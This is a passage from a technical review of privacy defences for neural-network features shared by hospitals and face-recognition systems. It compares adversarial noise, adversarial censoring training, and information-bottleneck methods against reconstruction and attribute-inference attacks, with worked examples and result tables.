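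However, the calculation covers only blind guessing, and a sensible attacker has better options. The options below are inferences, since Chen and colleagues tested none of them.

An attacker could generate noisy versions of their own X-rays under thousands of random masks and train a single decoder on all of them. The decoder would work without the victim's mask, because it would learn to rebuild images whichever half of the coordinates had moved. The pneumonia classifier similarly trains on vectors from five hospitals with five different masks. The digit classifier still reached 92.8% under these conditions, so different masks do not stop a network from learning. Rebuilding an image takes more information than classifying a digit, so the decoder might do worse than one trained for the right mask, but its error could well be below 0.082.

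The mask may also be visible in the published data, because each hospital uses one mask for all its records. A hospital's 10,000 vectors have the same spread as clean ones in the frozen coordinates, while noise of up to 50 in either direction should widen the spread in the others. Another hospital with the same encoder and similar patients could probably work out most of the mask by comparing these spreads with those of its own clean features, unless the features are so large that the noise barely shows. A fresh mask for every record would prevent this, but it would not stop a decoder trained on many masks.

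Finally, the attacker's guesses don't have to be independent. The error falls steadily as agreement rises, and Chen and colleagues already assume that the attacker can tell which mask best reconstructs other people's data. The attacker could therefore start from a random mask, change a few entries at a time and keep the changes that help, which would take far fewer attempts.

### Protecting a database of faces

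Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy-preserving Adversarial Facial Features*, use adversarial noise in AdvFace, a face-recognition system. A phone or camera runs the network's first three convolutional layers, called the encoder, and sends the resulting features to a server, which stores them and runs the remaining layers to recognise people. Wang and colleagues trust the server but assume that a thief may steal its database and can buy a client device to query its encoder.

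The server adds the noise, which creates a problem that the hospitals in ARS do not have. To measure the reconstruction error one needs the original image, and the server has only the features. It therefore trains a shadow model S, which is another name for a substitute decoder, and proceeds as follows:

1. It turns the features z into a shadow image, x̃ = S(z), which closely resembles the original face.
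2. It runs this image through the encoder to get shadow features, z̃ = E(x̃).
3. It changes z̃ step by step to increase the difference between x̃ and the image that S rebuilds from the changed features.
4. It stores the changed features and discards the original ones.

AdvFace adds noise in 40 steps, each changing a coordinate by at most 0.2. This limit can't be compared directly with the 50 in ARS, because the networks differ and the 0.2 applies to each step, not the total. A coordinate that moves in the same direction every time can shift by 8. The random noise that Wang and colleagues used for comparison also had 40 steps of at most 0.2, but random steps mostly cancel. If each were +0.2 or −0.2 with equal chance, the typical total would be about 1.3. The two kinds of noise therefore have the same limit per step, but the adversarial noise can be several times larger in total.

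The attacker trains a decoder on public photographs, uses it to rebuild faces from the stolen features, and tries to log in with the rebuilt faces. Wang and colleagues call this a replay attack. They ran it on three standard test sets: LFW (ordinary photographs), CFP-FP (frontal views paired with profiles) and AgeDB-30 (photographs of the same people at different ages).

| Test set | Replay success, no defence | Replay success, AdvFace | Recognition accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, AdvFace | Accuracy after retraining the server |
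|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | 97.40% | 4.03% | 98.13% | 96.43% | 97.78% |
| CFP-FP | 89.71% | 18.43% | 93.16% | 90.59% | 92.04% |
| AgeDB-30 | 84.53% | 16.67% | 87.57% | 85.10% | 86.35% |

Replay success is a more useful measure than PSNR here because it corresponds to a real harm. AdvFace reduced replay success on LFW by a factor of 24, although about one attempt in six still worked on the other two datasets. It also reduced PSNR on LFW from 27.9 to 7.0 dB, while random noise left it at 22.8 dB. The operator can add the adversarial noise without changing the recognition network, and retraining the server's layers on the noisy features recovers most of the lost accuracy. This makes AdvFace attractive for a system that already has millions of client devices.

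AdvFace appears to reduce accuracy much more on harder tests, so testing only on LFW would understate the loss. Mi, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Face Recognition Using Trainable Feature Subtraction*, found no public code for AdvFace and rebuilt it from the description. Their version scored 98.5% on LFW, against 99.8% for an unprotected recogniser. They also tested on IJB-B, a large collection, with the threshold set so that only one impostor in 10,000 would pass. There, the unprotected system accepted 94.1% of genuine matches, and the one with AdvFace accepted 70.2%. Their version may differ from the original, but the gap is too large to ignore.

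A bigger problem is that the attackers in Wang and colleagues' tests trained on clean features. An attacker who buys a client device gets clean features, because the server adds the noise later, but could run AdvFace on them before training. *FaceObfuscator*, a follow-up by Jin, Wang and colleagues, including some of the same researchers, reports that AdvFace cannot withstand a decoder retrained on protected features. Newer attacks such as *Conditioning Source and Velocity* (2026) also train on defended features.

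### Why the noise transfers to other decoders

Both ARS and AdvFace depend on transfer, meaning that noise that fools the substitute decoder must also fool the attacker's. Wang and colleagues tested this with three decoder architectures: a U-Net, a ResNet and a network that mirrors the encoder layer by layer. Each architecture served in turn as the defender's shadow model and as the attacker's decoder. They trained the shadow models and the attackers' decoders on different collections of faces.

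The choice of architecture made little difference. Across all nine combinations on LFW, the rebuilt faces had an SSIM between 0.20 and 0.29 and a PSNR between 6.6 and 7.5 dB. Noise made with the mirrored network was only slightly more effective against another mirrored network (SSIM 0.20) than against a ResNet (0.27) or a U-Net (0.26).

Wang and colleagues give a plausible explanation. All these decoders learn to reverse the same encoder, so they learn roughly the same mapping from features to images, and a change that disrupts one decoder's output tends to disrupt the others'. The hospitals therefore don't need to guess the attacker's architecture. By the same reasoning, transfer should fail when the attacker's decoder learns from noisy features, because it then learns a different mapping and the substitute is a poor guide to it. The digit experiment with masks fits this account, since the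 noise lost most of its effect when the attacker trained with exactly the victim's mask.

### Misleading an attribute classifier

Adversarial examples were first used for privacy to protect personal attributes. *AttriGuard* (Jia and Gong, 2018) is software on the user's side that changes a few of the user's phone app ratings to stop an attacker from inferring where the user lives. The data covered 16,238 users, 10,000 apps and 25 cities. AttriGuard has access to neither the attacker's classifier nor the user's true city, so it trains its own classifier and works in two phases.

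In the first phase, it finds the smallest change rᵢ for each city i that makes its classifier predict that city. The size ‖rᵢ‖₀ is the number of ratings it has to alter or add. In the second phase, it picks one of these changes at random, with probability Mᵢ for city i. It chooses the probabilities to be as close as possible to a target distribution p, such as the share of users in each city, without exceeding an average of β changed ratings:

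minimise Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/Mᵢ), subject to Σ Mᵢ‖rᵢ‖₀ ≤ β and Σ Mᵢ = 1

Suppose there are only two cities, each with a target probability of one half. The attacker's classifier already predicts the first city from a user's ratings, and making it predict the second would take eight changes. If AttriGuard can make four changes on average, it can pick each city half the time, so the classifier is equally likely to predict either. If it can make only two on average, it can pick the second city only a quarter of the time, and the classifier still predicts the first city three times out of four.

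If the software always changed a two-valued prediction to the wrong value, an attacker who noticed could reverse it. When the software instead draws the apparent city at random from the population's distribution, an attacker can learn little about the user from the prediction, although other traces of the real city may remain in the ratings.

Without protection, most attacks identified the right city 38% to 44% of the time, compared with 10% for always guessing the most common city. With about four changed ratings per user, the accuracy of most attacks, including one trained on noisy ratings, fell to around 10%. One of the most resistant attacks first tried to clean the data by keeping only the broad patterns shared by many users, but its accuracy also approached 10% as more ratings were changed. Jia and Gong acknowledge that an attacker with a better way of detecting the noise might succeed.

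The noise also transferred here, keeping the attacker's accuracy below 15% when the attacker and the defender trained on entirely different users. It worked better when both sides used neural networks than when the defender used logistic regression, a simpler linear method, and the attacker used a neural network. The type of model therefore mattered more here than it did for the face decoders.

ARS adapts the idea to feature vectors. To protect an attribute such as race, a hospital trains a classifier F on its own features and moves each vector so that F's output approaches a fixed vector r, whatever the patient's race:

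δ_A = −ε · sign(∇_z D(r, F(z)))

Chen and colleagues aim for a fixed answer rather than a wrong one because an attacker could flip an answer that was reliably wrong. AttriGuard picks at random for the same reason. To protect both the image and the attributes, the hospital averages the separate noises, using weights that add up to 1 so that the total stays within the bound.

They tested this on faces, with high cheekbones as the task and the labels "Male" and "Smiling" as private attributes. At a bound of 50, the accuracy of the attribute attacks could fall to about 50%. But protecting attributes and preventing reconstruction draw on the same noise budget. When all the noise targeted reconstruction, the PSNR of the attacker's reconstruction was 8.8 dB. It rose to 12.0 dB when half the noise targeted the two attributes, and to 19.1 dB when all of it did. The hospital also can't fully control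 what the noise affects. At a bound of 100, accuracy for "Smiling" dropped sharply even when none of the noise targeted it.

Noise designed to prevent reconstruction does little to hide attributes. In the test with five tasks, classifiers trained on features with a bound of 50 predicted "Male" with 90.0% accuracy, compared with 91.7% without noise. Chen and colleagues count this as a success because the features remain useful, but the same classifier would be an attack if sex were private. The hospitals in the example, which want to hide race, would have to name it in advance and use part of the noise to hide it. They cannot protect an overlooked attribute later, because the vectors are already public.

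### From noise to decoys

Later methods make larger and more structured changes to the features, which can easily reduce the server's accuracy on its intended task. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Split Learning* (2025) tested several ways to alter features so that a server could detect lipstick in a photograph but not a hat. One strategy often reduced both the attacker's accuracy and the server's to near-random guessing.

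*DecoyFace* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients to decide which part of the features to replace, with the aim of making the attacker rebuild a convincing picture of the wrong person. An attacker who recovers a blurred face can tell that a defence is in place and that a better attack might be worthwhile, whereas a sharp picture of a stranger doesn't reveal the defence.

Like ARS, they start with a substitute decoder and the gradient of its reconstruction error. Their features have 64 channels, so averaging the gradient over image positions gives 64 numbers per face. They then find the 32 directions in which these averaged gradients vary most across many faces. Changes along these directions affect the rebuilt image much more than equal changes along the remaining directions.

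The client then replaces the 32 sensitive components with those of another person, the decoy. It splits the remaining components into 16 groups, keeps three random groups from the real face and fills the others with pieces from a bank of 5,000 faces. It also multiplies the whole vector by a random power of two. The server knows the sensitive directions, so it can remove the decoy exactly by projecting the vector onto the remaining directions. It recognises the person from what is left, but Ren and colleagues have to train the server's layers to do this, which makes DecoyFace less convenient than AdvFace.

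DecoyFace's recognition accuracy on LFW was 99.77%. An attacker with a U-Net decoder obtained a valid face almost every time, but the face matched the true person in only 2.9% of cases. The match rate was 0.7% for a newer attack from *What Your Features Reveal* (2025), which needs only queries and fewer than 4,096 pairs of images and features. On IJB-B, at the same strict threshold as before, DecoyFace accepted 91.1% of genuine matches, compared with 75.2% for the version of AdvFace that Ren and colleagues rebuilt.

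Accuracy and privacy both depend heavily on how many real groups are kept. On another test set, CPLFW, keeping three gave 91.2% recognition accuracy and exposed the true identity in 2.6% of cases. Keeping two reduced accuracy to 81.0%, and keeping four raised exposure to 83.5% without improving accuracy. A client that kept slightly too much of the real face would therefore lose most of its protection, and the operator could not detect this from recognition accuracy. Leaving out the random scaling also raised exposure, to 72.9%.

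It is also unclear what data the attackers' decoders were trained on. Ren and colleagues let the attacker query the client, which should provide protected features paired with the true faces. A decoder trained on such pairs would be unlikely to reconstruct the decoy, yet on CPLFW the rebuilt face matched the chosen decoy 30% of the time. This suggests that the decoders may have been trained on clean features. If so, the low exposure rates are little evidence of protection against an attacker who trains on protected ones.

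## Training the encoder against a simulated attacker

Adversarial noise changes features after the encoder has produced them. The hospitals could instead train the encoder to produce features that are useful to a pneumonia classifier but not to an attacker. This is called adversarial representation learning, or censoring. After training, protection takes almost no extra computation, because a hospital runs each X-ray through the encoder once and sends the result. However, someone has to train a new encoder and decide beforehand which attack it should resist.

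### The minimax game

The basic version has three networks. The encoder f turns an X-ray x into features, the task model c predicts the diagnosis y from them, and a simulated attacker a predicts a private attribute s, such as race, from the same features. One objective covers all three:

min over f, c of max over a of [L_task(c(f(x)), y) − λ · L_attack(a(f(x)), s)]

The attacker affects only the second term, which is subtracted, so it maximises the expression by minimising its own loss. The encoder and the task model minimise the expression, so training pushes the encoder towards a low task loss and a high attack loss. The weight λ controls how much the attack loss counts relative to the task loss. At λ = 0, this is ordinary training. If λ is very large, the best encoder gives every patient the same vector, which hides everything but is useless for diagnosis.

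A training round goes like this:

1. The hospital draws a batch of, say, 64 X-rays and runs them through the encoder.
2. It holds the encoder fixed and updates the attacker to predict race better from these features.
3. It holds the attacker fixed and computes the combined loss. The gradient flows back through the attacker and the task model into the encoder, which moves to raise the attack loss and lower the task loss. The task model also takes a step to lower its own loss.

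Suppose the task loss is 0.30, the attack loss is 0.40 and λ is 0.5, which gives a total of 0.10. An encoder update that raises the task loss to 0.33 and the attack loss to 0.60 lowers the total to 0.03, so it is worth making. In the next round the attacker adapts to the new features, its loss falls to perhaps 0.50, and the encoder has to change again. When training ends, the hospital discards the simulated attacker and keeps the encoder.

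In *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, Edwards and Storkey (2015) used an early version of this game, mainly to make decisions fairer. On about 100,000 US hospital records, they trained a network to predict whether a patient would be readmitted while hiding whether the patient was white. Their loss could also include a decoder's error, to keep the features useful for other tasks. They used the same method to remove surnames printed over photographs of faces, with an attacker that judged whether a picture still contained text. Removing doctors' annotations from X-rays would be a similar task.

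The researchers found the training unstable. The encoder receives weak gradients when the attacker is too good and uninformative ones when it is too poor. By default, they alternated between updating the encoder and the attacker. Pausing the attacker's updates when its accuracy rose above 90%, and the encoder's when the attacker's accuracy fell below 60%, sometimes helped.

In *Minimax Filter*, Hamm (2016) retrained the attacker more thoroughly, solving at least approximately for the best attacker before every encoder update. The method relies on a 1967 theorem by Danskin, which says that if the current encoder has a single best attacker, the slope of the worst-case loss equals the slope computed with that attacker held fixed. The encoder can therefore be updated against that attacker alone. Simple attackers such as regularised logistic regression meet the single-best-attacker condition,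 but for deep networks the procedure is only a heuristic.

One of Hamm's tests was to recognise activities such as walking or sitting from a smartphone's motion sensors while hiding which of 15 people carried the phone. On the raw data, classifiers recognised the activity 97% of the time and the person 70% of the time. The filter cut identification accuracy to nearly the 6.7% expected by chance, with little loss on the activity task. Hamm also showed how to hide several attributes at once, by training one attacker for each and adding up their weighted losses. But every attacker in these tests was a logistic regression, so the results are weak evidence of what a neural network could recover.

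### Reconstruction or attributes?

Like adversarial noise aimed at attributes, training against an attribute attacker protects only those that someone thought to name. A reconstruction attacker needs no attribute labels. Xiao, Tsai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Learning of Privacy-Preserving and Task-Oriented Representations*, replace the attribute classifier with a decoder g:

min over f, c of [L_task − λ₁ · ‖g(f(x)) − x‖² − λ₂ · L_perceptual]

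The perceptual term is a distance similar to LPIPS. Between encoder updates, the decoder is trained to rebuild images as closely as possible. This method is one of the two that Chen and colleagues compared with ARS on photographs of faces.

Xiao and colleagues used 160,000 celebrity photographs for the encoder and another 40,000 for the attacker. The task was to predict 40 facial attributes, scored with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for random ones. To measure privacy, they ran the real and rebuilt faces through a face-verification network and compared the resulting features, with a score of 1 meaning identical. The next table shows the results for increasing values of the perceptual weight λ₂.

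| λ₂ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task score | 0.631 | 0.582 | 0.455 | 0.255 | 0.000 |
| Similarity of rebuilt face | 0.631 | 0.575 | 0.545 | 0.502 | 0.294 |

At a weight of 10, the task model did no better than chance and the decoder produced roughly an average face, which still scored 0.294. A weight of 5 was a poor trade-off because the task score fell by 60% while the attacker kept more than 60% of its advantage over the average face. Using the pixel error alone reduced the task score less, from 0.641 to 0.612, and lowered the face similarity from 0.585 to 0.513 against the stronger of two attackers. But the SSIM of the rebuilt images rose from 0.240 to 0.277, so by that measure protection got slightly worse.

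Training the encoder for a narrower task protected identity better than adding an adversary. In a separate attack, Xiao and colleagues trained a network to predict a face's identity features from the shared features. The predicted features had a similarity of 0.835 to the real ones without protection and 0.574 with adversarial training. An encoder trained only to detect smiles, without an adversary, reached 0.494, and adding the adversary lowered this only to 0.489. Other methods extend this approach by removing unneeded information directly, without a trained attacker.

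The protection appeared strongest when the client ran only the first layer, where face similarity fell from 0.98 to 0.36 without hurting task performance. At the last layer, it fell only from 0.54 to 0.51. However, the decoder mirrored the encoder, so the attacker had only a very shallow network to use on the first layer's features. A deeper decoder might well have rebuilt the faces.

The hospitals in the example want to hide both the image and the patient's race. *DeepObfuscator* (2019), by Ang Li and others, handles such cases by training the encoder against a decoder and an attribute classifier together. Like the method of Xiao and colleagues, it requires knowing the task in advance.

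Some of the same researchers removed this requirement. Li, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *TIPRDC*, replace the task loss with a term that rewards the encoder for keeping information about the input:

max over f of [λ · min over a of L_attack(a(f(x)), s) + (1 − λ) · I(x; f(x), s)]

The last term is the mutual information between the image and the pair of features and private attribute. Because the pair already includes the attribute, also encoding it in the features does not increase this term. A separate network estimates the term by learning to distinguish an image's own features from those of another image. Before adversarial training starts, the encoder and attacker train together to predict the attribute, so that the attacker is already competent when the encoder begins training against it. For each batch, the attacker then updates first, followed by the estimator and the encoder.

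On the celebrity photographs, raising λ from 0 to 1 cut the attacker's accuracy on the label "young" from 81.9% to 65.6%, while the accuracy of a classifier for grey hair fell from 91.5% to 84.4%. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how often each label occurs, because the labels in this collection are unbalanced. Xiao and colleagues avoided plain accuracy for this reason.

In another test, Li and colleagues hid gender and tried four attacker architectures, whose accuracy ranged only from 59.0% to 61.1%. Encoders also transferred between datasets. One trained on a smaller face collection limited the attacker to 59.7% accuracy on the celebrity photographs, compared with 58.8% for an encoder trained on those photographs. This suggests one hospital could train an encoder for the other four.

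TIPRDC suits hospitals that want to publish features for future tasks, but it does not hide the image. Its objective rewards keeping everything except the named attribute, and a decoder rebuilt more detailed faces as λ fell. To hide the image, the hospitals would have to add a reconstruction attacker, which would directly conflict with the information term.

### An attacker who is always wrong

Training the encoder to maximise the attacker's error can leave the private attribute exposed. Suppose the attribute is sex, half the patients are women, and the attacker assigns a probability p to the correct answer, which gives a loss of −ln p. An attacker who learns nothing assigns 50% each time and has a loss of 0.69. One who assigns only 1% to the correct answer has a loss of 4.6, so maximising the loss favours this outcome. But the features then reveal almost everything about the patient's sex,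 because reversing the attacker's answers makes them correct. This flipping problem led Chen and colleagues to aim for a fixed answer.

A perfect attacker would prevent this by flipping its own answers. Its best loss never exceeds the entropy of the attribute, because it can always ignore the features. Real attackers lag behind the encoder, so the encoder can raise their loss by temporarily reversing how the features encode the attribute.

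Maximum-entropy training avoids this by rewarding uncertainty. The encoder maximises the entropy of the attacker's prediction, which for two values is

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

This peaks at p = 0.5, so the encoder is no longer rewarded for making the attacker certain but wrong. For an unbalanced attribute, the target should arguably be the population's proportions. If 90% of patients belong to one group, an attacker that learns nothing from the features should assign that group a probability of 90%, not 50%.

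*Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training* (Klein and Nabi, 2025) reports results for both objectives. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes that form 20 broader groups, the task was to predict the group while hiding the class. An attacker identified the class 80% of the time after training that maximised the attacker's error, but only 16% after maximum-entropy training. Maximum-entropy training helped much less in the other comparisons. It lowered attack accuracy from 68% to 65% on census records, and the two objectives tied at 57% on a set of faces and at 80% on German credit records. The error-maximising method's CIFAR-100 scores, 74% for the task and 80% for the attack, are also identical to its scores on the credit records, so the large gap may be a copying mistake.

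Their own method, focal entropy, changes which classes the attacker should confuse. Ordinary entropy pushes the attacker's predictions toward an even spread over all 100 classes, which conflicts with revealing the group. Focal entropy assigns half the probability to the few classes most similar to the true one and half to all the others. It raised task accuracy from 70% to 82% while the attack's accuracy stayed at 16%. No training objective could push the attack much lower at that task accuracy, because each group contains five classes, and someone who knows the group 82% of the time can guess the class about 16% of the time.

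### Diffusion attackers and several servers

Modern attackers often use diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. In *From Split to Share*, Liu, Wen and colleagues (2025) train PrivDFS-AT, a split-inference system, against such a model. The system also divides the features among several servers so that none receives the whole set.

The client runs one convolutional layer, blurs and mixes the features, adds noise, then shuffles the features and splits them into three shares. Each server runs its own network on one share and returns a partial result, and the client combines the three results. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 92.5% with all three shares combined, but 10.8%, 8.5% and 10.4% with each share alone, about the same as guessing among ten classes.

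For the adversarial stage, the defender trains one diffusion model per share to reconstruct the input. It then freezes these models and updates the client and server networks to minimise

L_task + λ · (1/N) Σ [SSIM(x, x̃ᵢ) − MSE(x, x̃ᵢ)]

where x̃ᵢ is the image rebuilt from share i and N is the number of shares. The two stages alternate. Liu and colleagues tested the result with diffusion attackers trained on part of the system's own training set:

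| Data | Adversarial training | Task accuracy | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | No | 92.37% | 14.5 dB | 0.472 |
| CIFAR-10 | Yes | 92.34% | 11.8 dB | 0.268 |
| Celebrity faces | No | 90.81% | 9.6 dB | 0.159 |
| Celebrity faces | Yes | 90.43% | 8.4 dB | 0.111 |

The adversarial stage lowers accuracy very little, but the steps before it provide most of the protection and cause most of the accuracy loss. Ordinary split inference was 96.8% accurate on CIFAR-10, four points higher than PrivDFS. Without the step that cuts the feature map into patches and rearranges them, accuracy returned to 96.4%, but SSIM rose to 0.909. The attackers in the test also had less data than the simulated attackers used in training, which had the full training set.

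PrivDFS depends on the servers not pooling their shares. Liu and colleagues assume that an attacker controls fewer than half of the servers, although they also tested an attacker who held three of six shares. PrivDFS could suit a hospital that buys computing from three unrelated companies. It would not help the five hospitals if they publish their features, because anyone could download all the shares.

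### Why defeating the training attacker is not enough

The attack loss tells the hospital how much one attacker extracted, which is only a lower limit on what the features contain. If H(s) is the entropy of the private attribute, then

I(f(x); s) ≥ H(s) − L_attack

with everything measured in bits. Suppose half the patients are women and the simulated attacker has a loss of one bit, no better than tossing a coin. The formula then says only that the features share at least zero bits with the patient's sex. They could still share the full bit, in a form that this attacker failed to read. The encoder's training lowers the right-hand side, and nothing forces the left-hand side to follow.

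Xiao and colleagues acknowledge the same problem for images. A decoder's output cannot contain more information about the X-ray than the features it was computed from, so degrading the output does not show that the features are safe.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018) demonstrated the failure for text in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. They trained text classifiers while an adversary tried to predict the writers' demographic attributes from the features. By the end of training, the adversary did no better than chance on held-out data. But when they froze the encoder and trained a new classifier to predict the same attributes from its features, the new classifier did substantially better than chance. A likely reason is that the simulated attacker trains against an encoder that keeps changing, while a real attacker can train against a fixed one. Elazar and Goldberg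 advised against relying on adversarial training to remove sensitive information.

Song and Shmatikov found much the same across images, text and health records. They call the underlying problem overlearning, in which a network trained for a simple task also learns to recognise attributes the task does not require. They trained each encoder against an attacker with two hidden layers, then trained a new attacker with the same architecture on the finished features, so its advantage did not come from a larger network. Some earlier work had looked more successful because it tested with logistic regression, which is weaker than the attacker used in training.

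They also developed a de-censoring step for attackers who have their own labelled records and can query the encoder:

1. The attacker trains an ordinary network on these records to predict the private attribute. Its internal features, z_aux, are rich in the information that censoring was supposed to remove.
2. The attacker runs the same records through the victim's encoder to get censored features z.
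3. A small network T learns to turn one into the other, by minimising ‖T(z) − z_aux‖².
4. A classifier learns to predict the attribute from T(z). The attacker then applies T and this classifier to the victim's features.

T takes only the censored features as input, so it cannot restore information that censoring actually removed. It probably helps because matching a whole vector gives the attacker more guidance per record than matching a single label.

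| Task and private attribute | Task accuracy before and after censoring | Guessing the attribute | Attack before censoring | Attack after censoring | With de-censoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's mortality index; age band | 84.3%, 80.2% | 16.0% | 32.5% | 32.0% | 32.6% |
| Gender from a face; race | 90.4%, 90.2% | 42.5% | 62.2% | 53.3% | 59.4% |
| Gender from a face; identity | 98.8%, 97.9% | 1.4% | 33.7% | 30.2% | 40.4% |
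| Indoor or outdoor photograph; type of scene | 91.4%, 90.8% | 1.4% | 31.0% | 12.6% | 19.7% |
| Age from a tweet; author | 76.2%, 58.0% | 6.9% | 38.5% | 34.3% | 36.6% |
| Score of a Yelp review; author | 57.8%, 56.8% | 15.9% | 33.1% | 27.3% | 31.4% |

The results on health records are the most discouraging for the hospitals. Censoring lowered task accuracy by four points and the attack's success by half a point. When the attacker was inferring race, censoring removed about nine of its twenty points of advantage over guessing, and de-censoring recovered six of them. When the attacker was inferring identity, the attack with de-censoring did better than the original attack on unprotected features.

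In a further test, the task was to identify people from photographs of their heads, and the secret was whether two heads came from the same picture. Censoring reduced the attack's accuracy to 70.0%, close to the 68.5% expected from guessing, but it also reduced accuracy on the task from 77.3% to 52.0%.

### Better opponents

Song and Shmatikov found that raising the weight λ, the easiest response, didn't help. On the identity and tweet tests, a higher weight reduced task accuracy, while the attack's accuracy stayed about the same or fell slightly. On the race and Yelp tests, a higher weight made the attack more accurate. They suspect that the simulated attacker came to dominate the training. Task accuracy was also sensitive to the weight when they censored early layers. With the gender classifier for the 500 people in the identity test, censoring the first layer lowered task accuracy by 1.7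 points at a weight of 0.5 and by 45 points at a weight of 1.

A stronger simulated attacker should help more. *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022) warns that an encoder trained against a weak attacker may still leak to a strong one, and proposes a series of increasingly powerful attackers as future work. Elazar and Goldberg tried larger attackers and several at once, which reduced the leakage but did not eliminate it. Using several attackers makes it harder for the encoder to exploit a weakness in one network, but it multiplies the computation needed for training, and a real attacker can still use a network unlike any of them.

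Klein and Nabi instead tested their finished encoder with a classifier of about twice the capacity of the training attacker. Accuracy at identifying the person in a celebrity photograph rose only from 0.7% to 0.9%. This is encouraging, but with 10,177 people in the collection, 0.9% is still about 90 times the rate for random guessing. Doubling the size of a network is also a weaker test than de-censoring.

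Another approach is to choose an attacker simple enough to solve exactly. Sadeghi, Wang and Boddeti (2020), in *Adversarial Representation Learning With Closed-Form Solvers*, use kernel ridge regression, which fits curved relationships but has a formula for its best solution. In the plain linear version, if Z holds the features of all the records and S their private attributes, the best attacker has the weights

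V = (ZᵀZ + μI)⁻¹ ZᵀS

where I is the identity matrix and μ is a small constant that keeps the weights from growing too large. The encoder can train through this formula, so the attacker never lags behind and cannot be stuck giving reversed answers. Sadeghi and colleagues report more stable training as a result. Hamm had already shown that if the encoder and the task model are linear too, and both losses are squared errors, the whole game reduces to finding the eigenvectors of one matrix, with no alternating updates at all.

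The benefits vary a great deal between datasets. In the results that Klein and Nabi collected, a related kernel method called KerSARL cut the attack's accuracy on one set of faces to 20%, compared with 57% for maximum-entropy training, while task accuracy fell from 89% to 86%. But KerSARL protected slightly less well than maximum-entropy training on census records, where the attack's accuracy was 67%, two points higher, and on credit records, where it was 81%, one point higher.

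An exact solution guarantees the best attack only within the chosen family. Another hospital with the encoder and 10,000 labelled X-rays could train any network it likes instead of using ridge regression. *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation* (Zhao, Chi and colleagues, 2020) studies what the game can guarantee against worst-case attackers, which is closer to what the hospitals need.

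## Removing information the task does not need

An encoder that defeats one simulated attacker may still leak information to another. A hospital could avoid this by limiting how much information about the X-ray the features carry. Such a limit would hold against every attacker, including future ones, because none can extract information the features do not contain.

The usual way to state this goal is the information bottleneck, which Deng, Lu and Duan (2025), in *InfoDecom*, write as

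min over Z of λ · I(X; Z) − I(Y; Z)

where X is the X-ray, Z the features and Y the diagnosis. The weight λ sets the balance between hiding the image and keeping the diagnosis. Because I(X; Z) is so hard to compute, each method below replaces it with something easier, and the protection depends on how good the replacement is.

### Learning noise for a fixed network

Mireshghallah, Taram and colleagues (2019), in *Shredder*, leave the network alone and learn only the noise. They assume that the server knows the client's layers and has unlimited computing power. Starting with a random noise vector n, as long as the feature vector z, they adjust it to minimise

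L_task(z + n) − α · Σ |nᵢ|

The first term keeps the server's predictions accurate and the second makes the noise larger. The gradients flow back through the server's layers and stop at the noise. For AlexNet, an image classifier with 1,000 classes, a tenth of one pass through the training data was enough to train the noise.

If the device always added the same vector, the server could subtract it. So Mireshghallah and colleagues fit a Laplace distribution (a symmetric curve with a sharp peak) to the learned values, and save its two parameters and the rank order of the values. They collect 20 such patterns. For each input, the device picks one at random, draws new values from its distribution and arranges them in the saved order. Generating and adding the noise took about 3% as long as sending the features.

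On handwritten digits, the estimated mutual information between image and features fell from 302 bits to 19, while accuracy fell by 1.3%. On AlexNet, it fell from 12,662 bits to 4,439, while accuracy fell by 2%. A label with 1,000 possible values needs at most 10 bits, so by this estimate nearly all the remaining information was still unnecessary. Mireshghallah and colleagues acknowledge that mutual information is an average and does not guarantee privacy for any one user.

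The saved order may be a serious weakness, although this was not tested. Large random samples look almost identical once sorted. With 10,000 values, the middle one varies by less than 1% of the noise's overall standard deviation, though the extremes vary much more. The noise is so close to one of 20 fixed patterns that someone who copied the patterns from a device could subtract each in turn and keep the cleanest result. A random choice among 20 patterns can hide at most log₂ 20, or 4.3 bits, and any further protection must come from the small variation within each pattern. The estimated reductions may therefore be too optimistic.

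### A penalty on distance correlation

A hospital that trains its own encoder can penalise features for following the image too closely. Vepakomma, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *NoPeek*, train the encoder and the server's layers to minimise

α₁ · DCor(X, Z) + α₂ · L_task

DCor is the distance correlation, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures whether images that are far apart also have features that are far apart. Unlike ordinary correlation, it detects curved relationships and can compare an image of 50,176 values with a vector of 768.

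Suppose three X-rays differ only in brightness, with values of −1, 0 and 1, and the encoder outputs the square of the brightness: 1, 0 and 1. The ordinary correlation is zero, because the feature rises on both sides of the middle. The distance correlation takes four steps:

1. Measure the distance between every pair. The first and second images are 1 apart, the second and third are 1 apart, and the first and third are 2 apart. For the features, these distances are 1, 1 and 0.
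2. Write each set of distances as a 3 by 3 table. From every entry, subtract its row's average and its column's average, then add the average of the whole table.
3. Multiply the two tables entry by entry and add up the products, which gives 0.89. Doing the same for each table with itself gives 4.44 for the images and 1.78 for the features.
4. Divide 0.89 by √(4.44 × 1.78) and take the square root of the result. The distance correlation is 0.56.

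A feature equal to the brightness would score 1, and one that was the same for all three images would score 0.

The distance correlation penalty needs no second network. It is computed from the distances between pairs of examples, and a batch of 64 X-rays has 2,016 pairs. Once training ends, the device has no extra work. But in split learning, the first features leave the hospital before the penalty has had time to take effect. Vepakomma and colleagues therefore have the client first train its own layers alone, lowering the features' distance correlation with the images while preserving their distance correlation with the labels. The client sends nothing until this training is finished.

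NoPeek reduced the distance correlation from 0.6 to 0.22. On face photographs, the classifier remained 82% accurate, while uniform noise strong enough to prevent reconstruction reduced its accuracy to chance. The attacker's decoder tended to produce something close to an average face.

A low distance correlation does not limit what an attacker can recover, because distances depend mostly on the coordinates that vary most. If one coordinate varies widely with the diagnosis and another varies slightly with the patient's identity, the second hardly affects the distance correlation, but a decoder can still scale it up to recover the identity.

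### Choosing what to remove for each image

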